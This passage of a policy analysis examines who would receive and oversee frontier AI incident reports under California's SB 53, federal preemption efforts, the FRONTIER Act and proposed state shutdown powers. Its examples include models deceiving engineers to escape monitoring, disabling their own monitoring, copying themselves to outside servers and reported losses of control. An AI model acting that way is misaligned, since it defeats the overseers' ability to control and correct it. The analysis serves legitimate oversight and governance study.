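The California Legislature let Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow to satisfy the state's incident reporting rules. The federal document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer tells Cal OES that it wants to use the federal standard, it complies with the state's rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones.

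The state would keep some power over the developer. A company that chose the federal standard and then broke it would violate SB 53, so the attorney general could presumably seek penalties from a large developer that failed to report. In this way, even voluntary federal guidance could bind a company that relied on it. But state officials would have trouble noticing a violation, because they might have neither the report nor any other sign of an incident.

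A designation would not affect the internal-use risk summaries, which SB 53 requires in a different section, so Cal OES would still receive them. But it might not receive the incident reports that could show whether the companies' risk assessments were right. The yearly report would shrink because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If every large developer switched to the federal standard, Cal OES could truthfully report no incidents in a year when a federal agency had received reports of ten.

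The equivalence test compares what developers must report but doesn't cover what happens to the reports afterward. Cal OES could designate a strict federal rule even if the federal agency had no duty or staff to read the reports and no inspector general.

The designation would be one of the easiest of Cal OES's decisions to check. Cal OES would have to adopt a regulation, which normally means publishing a proposal, taking comments for at least 45 days and submitting the final text to the state's Office of Administrative Law. An advocacy group could challenge the agency's reasoning in court without seeing any secret files. Cal OES also "shall revoke" a designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, so a judge could order it to do so.

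Cal OES does not appear to have designated a federal alternative so far. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers to the state's portal and mentions no other option. There is also no obvious candidate. The cyber incident reporting law that Congress passed in 2022 concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, so it would be a poor substitute for a rule about models that deceive their developers.

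### Federal law and federal contracts

SB 53 has a clause making it inapplicable where federal law preempts it, but the clause changes little because the US Constitution already makes valid federal law supreme. The act's severability clause is more important. If a court or Congress removed one of the act's duties, the others would remain in force wherever they could work without it. A federal law about incident reports might therefore leave the risk summaries and whistleblower protections in place.

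Under a separate exception, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, a Defense Department contract might forbid a developer to tell outsiders how its model behaves on a classified network. If the model deceived the developer on that network, the developer could lawfully leave the event out of its reports to Cal OES. A contract that only required the developer to tell the department first would not strictly conflict with SB 53, because the developer could do so and still report to California within 15 days.

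Few people could check whether a company had used this exception properly. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell Cal OES that it is relying on a federal contract, and the contract may be secret. A state auditor who found no report on file could not tell whether there had been no incident, the company had hidden one, or the report had been withheld because of a federal contract. The Defense Department's inspector general could read the contract but would have little reason to ask what California should have received. The Legislature could partly fix this by requiring developers to tell Cal OES, without describing the incident, whenever they withhold a report under a federal contract.

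### Attempts to override the state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. If the House version had become law, California probably could not have enforced SB 53, and no federal office would have received the reports instead. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September and, in his signing statement, offered it as a model for others, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework," according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

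President Trump tried a different route in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and made states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money.

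Two parts of the order bear on SB 53. The order required Commerce's review to cover laws that may compel developers "to disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025). It also told the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models once Commerce had identified the onerous laws. That standard would preempt conflicting state laws and could change who holds the reports. But the commission's authority over AI models is doubtful, since Congress put it in charge of communications by wire and radio.

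The executive order does not displace any state law by itself. For a law to be blocked, Commerce must refer it to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. Commerce's evaluation was due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but Commerce does not appear to have published it.

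The Justice Department's first target was Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order had singled out. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over that law on April 9, and the department joined the case later in the month. Its intervention appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court ruled.

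A state can thus retreat under pressure without losing a case. Colorado had to do so publicly, by passing a new statute. Cal OES could retreat by asking developers fewer questions or reading "critical safety incident" more narrowly, and hardly anyone outside the agency would notice. Nothing suggests that it has done this in response to the order.

Neither the task force nor a developer appears to have sued over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois act, and no federal agency appears to have issued a formal finding against them. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation could preempt a law like Colorado's original act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports. The FTC's proposal concerns the accuracy of AI output,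 so it would be hard to apply to a confidential incident report.

A lawsuit against SB 53 would face other difficulties. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the order points the task force toward arguing that a state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations. The commerce argument looks fairly weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's pork rules even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. The second argument requires a conflicting federal regulation, and there are hardly any federal rules on AI incident reporting.

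The First Amendment may offer challengers a better chance. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation. But the state planned to publish those reports, which covered contested political subjects. A confidential account of how a model evaded its developer's monitoring is much closer to the factual reports companies routinely file with regulators.

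### Bills in Congress after the midterms

Congress could settle the matter by statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft's wording could displace all three states' laws on frontier developers. If state law came back into force after three years, Cal OES would have to rebuild its program and would have no reports from the years in between.

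In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports, write rules and license private auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Those auditors would continually assess the largest developers. The Commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a BillTrack50 summary.

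Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws. Taken alone, the word "new" might exempt duties already in force when the bill passes, but the sponsors' purpose suggests otherwise. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says the bill would create a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state regulation.

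The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Unless it becomes law first, the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones, Broadband Breakfast reports.

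A federal floor would protect some state reports better than others. If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, a court might find California's 15-day rule weaker and let the federal one replace it. New York already has a 72-hour deadline and could argue that its rule was at least as strong. If the federal law had no equivalent of the internal-use risk summaries, California's requirement would be more protective on that point and would probably survive. Cal OES could then lose the incident reports but keep the summaries, the same result as under a designation. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question who would decide whether a state law is "more protective."

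*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. The new Congress looks unlikely to pass a broad ban on state laws without federal duties to replace them. A federal reporting law that sets minimum requirements seems more plausible, but its sponsors have yet to persuade Trump, who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

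### The voluntary federal framework

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *A View from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the order as a turn toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it amounts to one in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework,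 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Federal officials who can test a model may learn more about it than Cal OES can from a company's short written account. But access before release can't replace incident reports, because a model can deceive its developer during in-house research that never leads to a release, or months after the government has finished testing. Cal OES would also struggle to designate the framework as an equivalent standard, since the framework concerns access to models and the public cannot see how it works.

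That secrecy goes further than California's. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential, but Cal OES's duties are public. An inspector general examining the federal framework would first have to find out what officials had promised to do, and might learn that they were not required to read a company's submission.

Congress's access to the files may depend on how officials obtained them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps companies' confidential submissions from the public, but it lets the chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction obtain them. Those members could therefore request what Commerce collected when it forced Anthropic's withdrawal. The rule might not cover material that a company handed over voluntarily, outside the export control system. A committee could still subpoena that material, and Democrats will chair the committees from January.

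### One incident under three arrangements

In this example, a large developer discovers in March 2027 that a model it uses in-house has been deceiving its engineers to escape monitoring, and the event meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The table compares what would happen under current state law, under a federal standard that Cal OES designated, and under a federal law like the FRONTIER Act that displaced the state's rules.

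| | State law in force | Federal standard designated | State law displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the incident report? | Cal OES | A federal agency, and possibly nobody in California | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who receives the risk summaries? | Cal OES | Cal OES | A federal office, if the new law requires summaries |
| Who can audit the recipient? | The California state auditor | The federal agency's inspector general for the incident report; the state auditor for the summaries | The Commerce Department's inspector general |
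| Which legislature can demand the files? | The California Legislature | Congress for the incident report; the California Legislature for the summaries | Congress |
| Which court could order the recipient to do its duty? | A California superior court | A federal court for the incident report; a superior court for Cal OES's remaining duties | A federal court |
| Which records law applies? | The California Public Records Act, with SB 53's exemptions | The federal Freedom of Information Act for the incident report; California's act for the summaries | The federal Freedom of Information Act |

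If state law stays in force, the state auditor could see the reports but would usually need a committee vote or a statute to start an audit. Cal OES would probably not hold the only copies, because New York and Illinois have their own reporting rules.

If Cal OES had designated a federal standard, its file might contain only the developer's statement that it would follow that standard. The California auditor could examine how Cal OES judged the standard equivalent and whether it kept checking, but could not demand the incident report from a federal agency. The federal inspector general could see the report and start an investigation without anyone's vote. California's designation would not release the developer from its duties in New York and Illinois.

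If a federal law had displaced the state's, Commerce's inspector general would have a strong right to records but weak protection from dismissal, as federal inspectors general generally do. Congress could also call on the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor. A House committee can close a hearing by majority vote when disclosure would endanger national security, so members could question the under secretary about the report in private. A California legislative committee probably could not question Cal OES in private.

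The under secretary might also be less accountable to legislators than the director of Cal OES, whose appointment the California Senate votes on. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce secretary appoint the under secretary, so the US Senate would apparently have no confirmation vote.

Suing over an unread report would be harder in federal court than in California's courts. Federal law lets people sue when an agency unreasonably delays action, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such suits to specific actions that the law requires. An advocacy group could win only if the new federal statute required officials to review the reports, with wording like California's "shall review". The group would also have to show that the failure had injured it or its members. California has a similar requirement, but its judges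 often relax it.

If a federal agency held the reports, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and a judge could privately inspect any the agency refused to release. The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel for incident reports and would exempt assessment reports and their supporting materials from public requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. If that exemption didn't cover incident reports, the agency would probably rely on the general exemption for confidential commercial information.

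Preemption without a federal replacement would be far worse for oversight than any of these arrangements. Under a law like the 2025 moratorium, the developer might not report the incident to anyone, and the table's last column would be empty. The developer could report voluntarily to federal officials, but if it did not, overseers would have no file to review.

### Reports the state already holds

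A federal law that ended developers' duties would not automatically remove the reports Cal OES already held. They would still be California records, which the state auditor could examine and a legislative committee could subpoena. Because section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act concerns obligations on developers, Cal OES could still have to review the incident reports it had received, protect the risk summaries and send the Legislature its yearly report.

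The exemption from the California Public Records Act would probably survive as well. It limits the state's own disclosure law and imposes no duties on developers, so Congress would have little reason to preempt it. A greater danger is that California lawmakers might later repeal SB 53 as obsolete and forget to preserve the exemption for old reports. Cal OES would then have to rely on more general exemptions to keep those reports secret.

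The reports are more likely to be neglected than suddenly disclosed. The state might move the program's two employees to other work, and a report that nobody had opened when the law changed might stay unopened for good. Under section 12275 of the Government Code, Cal OES could destroy it only after the secretary of state determined that it had no further administrative, legal or fiscal value and did not belong in the State Archives. But agencies usually work from retention schedules, and an official worried about leaks might propose a short retention period. A legislator who wanted the files kept after the program ends could ask for its retention schedule now.

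The federal government might want Cal OES's files. SB 53 already lets Cal OES send it incident reports, though the sharing clause does not mention risk summaries. It is less clear whether Congress could force the state to hand over the files. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not conscript state officials to run a federal program, but it left open whether Congress may require them to provide information. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld federal limits on what states may disclose from drivers' records. Congress could therefore probably restrict what California discloses from its AI files, but it might not be able to make the state share them. A federal agency could avoid the dispute by demanding the same documents from the developers.

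SB 53's exemption would not protect a federal agency's copy of a report. The agency would answer requests for it under federal law, and the agency's inspector general could read it. California's auditor could still examine the original at Cal OES and any record of when staff first opened it.

Whether states could continue lawsuits over past violations would depend on the wording of the federal law. The 2025 moratorium would have forbidden states to "enforce" their AI laws, which could have ended a pending case over a company's failure to send a report. A law that only barred states from imposing obligations might let such a case continue. Attorney General Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack would be less likely to be preempted, because it relies on general laws of the kind the FRONTIER Act would preserve. His lawyers could still seek OpenAI's old reports as evidence.

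### One national recipient or several

Supporters of preemption usually emphasize the burden of different rules in different states. The Justice Department's memo on the task force quotes the president's warning about "50 different regulatory regimes", which he considers especially hard on start-ups. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an industry association's campaign for a single set of rules.

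This argument is weaker for frontier reporting than for AI regulation in general, because few start-ups train models large enough to be covered and the three states' laws are already similar. But the burden could grow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If ten states had such laws, a company might have to meet ten deadlines in the first days after a serious incident, and a secret report could leak from any of the ten states.

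The stronger argument for a federal recipient is that it could do more with the reports. Federal staff could compare an incident with classified intelligence about foreign hackers, or test the model themselves. They could also see reports from every developer in the country, including one that kept its research model within a state that has no reporting law. They already have overseers with decades of experience with secret files, while California would have to create or strengthen its own.

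The argument for sending reports to several recipients is that they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. If a federal official shelved a report to protect a favored company, New York's regulator and the Illinois attorney general might still have copies. State officials do not work for the president, so they could act when his administration preferred not to. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as filling a gap while the federal debate stalled. A similar gap could open even with a federal statute in force if the responsible agency neglected its duty.

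A single recipient could also have too much leverage over the companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department that received incident reports could suspend a developer's model. That power would be useful in an emergency, but it might lead a company's lawyers to disclose less in its reports. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could take a company's best models off the market, and the public has no good way to check how it makes that decision. Cal OES has no comparable power, so companies risk less by reporting to it candidly.

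Still, states that hold copies of the same reports may not all read them carefully, since each might rely on the others to oversee the developer. Three poorly supervised agencies might also take up more of developers' time than the safety gains justified. Ziosi and others hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy, but that requires someone in the state to study the reports and publish what they show.

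Congress could combine the two approaches by having developers file one report with a federal office, which would have to send copies promptly to states with similar laws. A statute could set a deadline for the office to review each report and require its inspector general to check once a year that the office had met those deadlines. The states would lose their separate forms and deadlines, but their attorneys general could still see what companies had disclosed. States that didn't want to store sensitive details could receive only the developer's name, the date of the report and the date a federal official read it.

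Without duties like these, moving the reports to a federal agency would probably leave the public worse off, even though federal overseers have stronger powers than California's. An inspector general can find that nobody opened a company's report, but if no law required anyone to open it, the agency can say it did nothing wrong. Cal OES cannot say that about companies' incident reports, at least, because state law requires it to review them.

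## New state powers proposed in 2026 and the checks on them

California officials may soon have powers well beyond reading AI companies' reports. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended letting officials shut down dangerous models and restrict the use of AI in designing its own successors. In December a state senator introduced a bill that would give Cal OES some of these powers. An agency needs closer supervision if it can stop a company's research than if it only stores reports, but most of the discussion has been about supervising the companies.

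### Two new laws and an executive order

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on private checks of AI. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system to certify independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess the safety and risks of AI models and systems. Assembly Bill 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether AI complies with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

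California's new AI laws do not seem to require frontier developers to hire verification organizations, because Newsom soon asked for advice on whether to make large developers use them. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest that the laws do require this.

He did so on September 18 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which set three deadlines for the Government Operations Agency:

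- By November 16, 2026, recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting Cal OES and national experts.
- By May 1, 2027, post the application requirements and criteria for verification organizations.
- By December 1, 2027, complete its initial duties under the AI auditor law and begin its continuing ones.

By its terms, the order creates no enforceable rights against the state, so nobody can sue under it to enforce these dates. If the agency missed the May deadline, a would-be verification organization would have to base any lawsuit on SB 813. Newsom's successor can also revoke the order.

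The order asked for advice on at least four changes. Large developers might have to host verification organizations in their labs and have them check the safety documents that state law requires. Frontier models might need a "kill switch" that a verification organization would regularly test. The state might also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that the kill switch had been part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

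All four changes concern what companies do. Newsom did not ask whether Cal OES could handle more reports or who should check its decisions about them.

### The November report and the December bills

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the governor's summary, it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would report more incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

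The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects supporters' reactions. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed a recommendation to treat companies as large frontier developers if they invest heavily in AI research, whatever their revenue. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, noted that the state could also require companies to correct problems.

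Wider incident reporting would give Cal OES much more to read. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents, besides the Hugging Face attack, in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. If the new definition covered such cases, one company could send dozens of reports to an AI program for which the governor had requested two positions.

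On December 7, the first day of the new legislative session, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Bonta as one of its sponsors. The bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. It would also cap the share of computing power a company could use for recursive self-improvement and require a waiting period before the company used a new model internally to train others. Cal OES would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, which he did not name, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided.

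Cal OES would also get powers it could use when AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, require companies to devote some of their computing power to reducing risk, and delay the internal use of new models (Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026)). Focal News reports that these powers would depend on certain findings "by lawmakers" but doesn't explain how lawmakers would make them. If legislators had to judge secret evidence about a particular model, they would need to discuss it in private, but California's constitution generally requires them to meet in public.

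McNerney proposed temporarily pausing recursive self-improvement and having outside evaluators continuously oversee AI development. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would also create safety standards and ensure that companies have emergency shutdown plans.

The table shows who would hold each power. Its last column describes checks under the state's general laws, because neither the governor's summary nor Focal News's accounts of the bills mention an inspector general, a required audit of the agency, notice to legislators or a special right of appeal.

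| Power | Status | Who would use it | Likely check under general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify verification organizations | Law | Government Operations Agency | A rejected applicant could sue; the state auditor could examine approvals |
| Register AI auditors | Law | Government Operations Agency | Much the same |
| Set baseline safety standards | Recommended | "The state" | Public comment and a court challenge, if the agency sets them by regulation |
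| Receive more incident reports | Recommended | Presumably Cal OES | The state auditor, usually after a committee vote |
| Order an emergency shutdown | Recommended | "The state" | The developer could sue |
| Adjust the cap and the waiting period | Becker's bill | Cal OES | The developer could sue; outsiders could compare the monthly reports |
| Delay the internal use of a model | Becker's bill | Cal OES | The developer could sue, but the public might never hear of the delay |

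Officials applying the cap would face difficult decisions about what counts as self-improvement, such as whether to include an experiment that a human researcher designs but an AI agent codes and runs. They would probably have to base these decisions on descriptions of secret research. If they were lenient with one lab and strict with another, the difference could matter more than the cap itself. The monthly reports would show outsiders the totals but not how officials had classified the work.

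### Why outside verifiers do not oversee the state

A verification organization working inside a lab could be a very good source of information for Cal OES because it could compare a developer's short account of an incident with the model's activity logs, which the agency has no express power to demand. Ziosi and others argue that California needs to strengthen this kind of outside assessment.

But a verifier's job is to examine the company. If it warned Cal OES that a model had been deceiving the company's engineers and heard nothing back, it could not inspect the agency's files to find out why. Complaining in public would also be awkward, because the Government Operations Agency, which will certify verification organizations, answers to the governor, as Cal OES does. A verifier that embarrassed one agency might worry about how the other would treat its next application.

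The Assembly Privacy Committee analyzed what appears to be an earlier version of the idea, in which a commission would have set standards, registered auditors and designated verification organizations. The governor might have had less control over a commission, depending on who appointed its members.

Certification is also another state decision for someone to check. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the November report but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. If developers do, verifiers will have some reason to go easy on them, and the public will depend on the Government Operations Agency to refuse or remove lax verifiers.

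Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Federal regulators relied on ratings from firms recognized by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the companies issuing the securities usually paid for those ratings. In 2009 the commission's inspector general criticized how the commission had approved and overseen the rating agencies. Investors could see by then that many ratings had been wrong, but showing how the commission had handled the firms required access to its files.

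California's state auditor could examine how the Government Operations Agency approved verifiers. The auditor's access to the verifiers' working papers is less certain, because it would depend on what the agency's staff could see. The Legislature could settle this by giving the agency, and therefore the auditor, a clear right to those papers.

Verifiers would still make neglect by Cal OES easier to prove. A verifier would have its own dated record of a warning, so Cal OES could not plausibly claim later that it hadn't known. The Legislature could also let verifiers tell the state auditor if Cal OES had not answered a serious warning within, say, 30 days. The verifier would need to send only the date and the company's name, and the auditor could then ask for the rest.

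### Shutdown orders as a test

The power to shut down a model is a good test of these arrangements because officials would have to use it quickly, on evidence the public could not see. In this hypothetical example, the Legislature has given Cal OES that power, and at nine one evening a verifier reports that a new model at a San Francisco lab has started disabling its own monitoring. The table lists the main decisions and who could review them under existing law.

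| Decision | Who could review it beforehand | Who could review it afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence reliable? | The governor's staff, if the official consults them | A judge, if the developer sues; the state auditor |
| Is the danger serious and immediate enough? | The governor's staff or the attorney general's lawyers | The same |
| Should the order cover one model, every copy or all training? | The developer, if the official asks for its view | The same |
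| When may the model restart? | A verifier, if the official asks it to test the repair | The same |
| Should the official leave the model running? | Nobody, if the official tells no one | The state auditor, after a complaint or a committee vote |

Courts would be fairly good at catching an official who used the power too readily, because a developer that lost its best model would notice at once and could afford lawyers. The developer would also know most of the evidence, since much of it would come from its own systems. The exceptions would be evidence from a whistleblower, a rival company or federal intelligence, which Cal OES might want to show only to the judge.

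The US Constitution generally requires the government to hear from a business before closing it, but allows exceptions in an emergency if a hearing follows promptly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop dangerous mining. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

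California already has a procedure that would suit a shutdown order. Sections 11460.10 to 11460.80 of the Government Code let an agency that has adopted the procedure by regulation make a temporary emergency decision to prevent immediate danger. The agency must give notice and a chance to respond if practicable, briefly explain its reasons, and begin a fuller proceeding within 10 days. The affected company can challenge the decision in court immediately, and the judge must hold a hearing within 15 days after the company serves its petition on the agency. The Legislature could require Cal OES to follow this procedure for shutdown orders.

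It could also require a judge's approval in advance, as for a search warrant. Judges can approve warrants by telephone, so this might take an hour or two. A model copying itself onto outside servers could do a lot in that time, and a judge woken at night would mostly have to trust the official's account. A better option might be to let the official act alone but have the order expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it.

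None of these checks would help if the official wrongly left the model running. The developer would have no reason to sue, and the public would not know that the official had faced a choice. Officials might hesitate for good reasons, such as weak evidence or the harm to hospitals and businesses that relied on the model. They might also fear a lawsuit or the anger of a company that employs thousands of Californians. A year without shutdown orders could mean that no model had been dangerous enough, or that Cal OES had ignored several warnings.

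The attorney general would be a poor choice to review these decisions, because his office would ordinarily defend Cal OES in court and Bonta is sponsoring the bill that would expand its powers.

The law on states of emergency is a possible model for the Legislature. Legislators can end an emergency proclaimed by the governor by passing a resolution in both houses, which the governor cannot veto. They could give themselves the same power over long shutdown orders, though they would have to debate those orders without revealing secret evidence.

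A governor might try to order a shutdown under existing emergency law, which lists "cyberterrorism" as a possible cause of a state of emergency. An AI agent's attack might not count as terrorism, but the list is not exhaustive. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing authority to act on the report. A shutdown under a general emergency proclamation would at least start with a public document, while an order to stop using an internal model might not.

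### Written reasons and regular audits

The Legislature could require Cal OES to write down its reasons whenever it decides that an event is not a critical safety incident or declines to act on a verifier's warning. If each explanation took two hours, 79 would take 158 hours, about four weeks of one employee's time.

Staff might copy the same paragraph into every file, and developers could use the explanations in their own defense. If Cal OES had written one about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's lawyers would certainly want it. But even a short explanation would show whether officials had considered the deception part of the definition. That seems worth these drawbacks, particularly since an auditor has little else to compare their decisions with.

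The state auditor already has a strong right to Cal OES's files, so a clause guaranteeing the auditor access by name would mainly help by preventing an argument over who has a "specific need to know". Requiring the auditor to inspect the files regularly would help more. At the auditor's rate of about $200 an hour, 20 hours a month would cost about $48,000 a year. If Cal OES objected that an auditor would distract its staff during a real emergency, the law could allow the inspection to be postponed for a few weeks.

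### Notice to named legislators

Cal OES could be required to notify a short list of legislators within 72 hours of issuing a shutdown order or refusing a verifier's request for one. The list might include the leaders of both parties in each house and the chairs of the privacy and emergency management committees. Legislators are used to this kind of arrangement because state finance officials already notify the leaders of the Joint Legislative Budget Committee before making some spending changes.

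Giving notice would take almost no effort, but the notice could leak. News that the state was about to stop a company's most valuable model would be worth a lot to competitors and anyone trading the company's shares. The notice could therefore omit technical details and, for a few days, even the company's name.

Legislators might also learn just enough to share the blame for a decision without being able to influence it. In 2003 the federal government told Senator Jay Rockefeller about a secret surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate it, partly because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. A California law could reduce this problem by letting the legislators on the list take questions to the state auditor, who could check the files.

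### An inspector general or a commission

A dedicated inspector general is hard to justify for a two-person program that mostly receives documents. The case would be much stronger if Cal OES were adjusting research limits for five companies every quarter and deciding whether to shut down their models. The inspector general would then have regular work, and a decision that was too strict or too lenient could do serious harm.

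The governor's budget request for SB 53 was about $309,000 per position, so an office of three might cost about $930,000 a year. An inspector general shared between Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency could follow a case from when a verifier is certified to the agency's response to the verifier's warning. It would cost more and need people who understood both jobs. The governor would probably appoint the inspector general, as with the state's existing ones, so the law would need to protect the appointee from dismissal without good cause.

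A shared inspector general seems worth the money if Cal OES gets the powers in Becker's bill. If it only gets more incident reports, regular checks by the state auditor would probably be enough.

A proposed ballot initiative would give the powers to a different body, the California AI Safety Commission, which would be an independent state entity (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The commission could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm, conduct investigations and audits, and certify independent evaluators. In limited circumstances, it could also delay a company's plans to expand its AI's capabilities (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

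Members of a commission can disagree, and a dissenting member has both access to the evidence and a reason to speak up. An official working alone at Cal OES has no such colleague. But a commission could be slow in an emergency. This one would also certify the evaluators whose warnings it acted on, so it would need much the same outside review as Cal OES.

### Delayed publication

Cal OES could publish redacted incident reports and its own decisions after a fixed period, perhaps three years, unless it gave written reasons for withholding one. Most of the models involved would be obsolete by then. Researchers could then judge whether officials had recognized serious warnings, which auditors without technical training would find difficult.

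The time needed would depend on how carefully staff had to remove sensitive details. At four hours each, 100 reports would take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one employee's time. The main objection to publishing the reports is that one might reveal a method of escaping controls that still works on newer models, and Cal OES might not realize it. Companies might also write less if they knew the public would eventually read their reports. Publishing only the agency's reasons and the dates of its actions would avoid most of these problems, though researchers would learn less about the incidents.

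### The new governor and Legislature

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on". He said he would move quickly with the Legislature to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law, and that companies should not "grade their own safety". He did not say in his statement who would review the state's decisions. As a former state attorney general, he should know that it can be awkward to enforce a law while also representing the agency that administers it.

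At the introduction of Becker's bill, Bonta said that California must act "with urgency and aggressiveness" and that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53. Becker said he wanted to make sure humans controlled AI. Bullock cautioned that for incident reporting, a lot would depend on the wording of the legislation. Wording would also matter for any review of Cal OES, because the word "shall" could decide whether an official had to record a reason or notify a legislator.

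Without a special session, new powers passed in an ordinary bill in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, though a two-thirds vote in each house could make them effective immediately. Committees generally have to wait 30 days before hearing a new bill, so they could start work on Becker's bill in early January, within days of the deadline for Cal OES's first yearly report.
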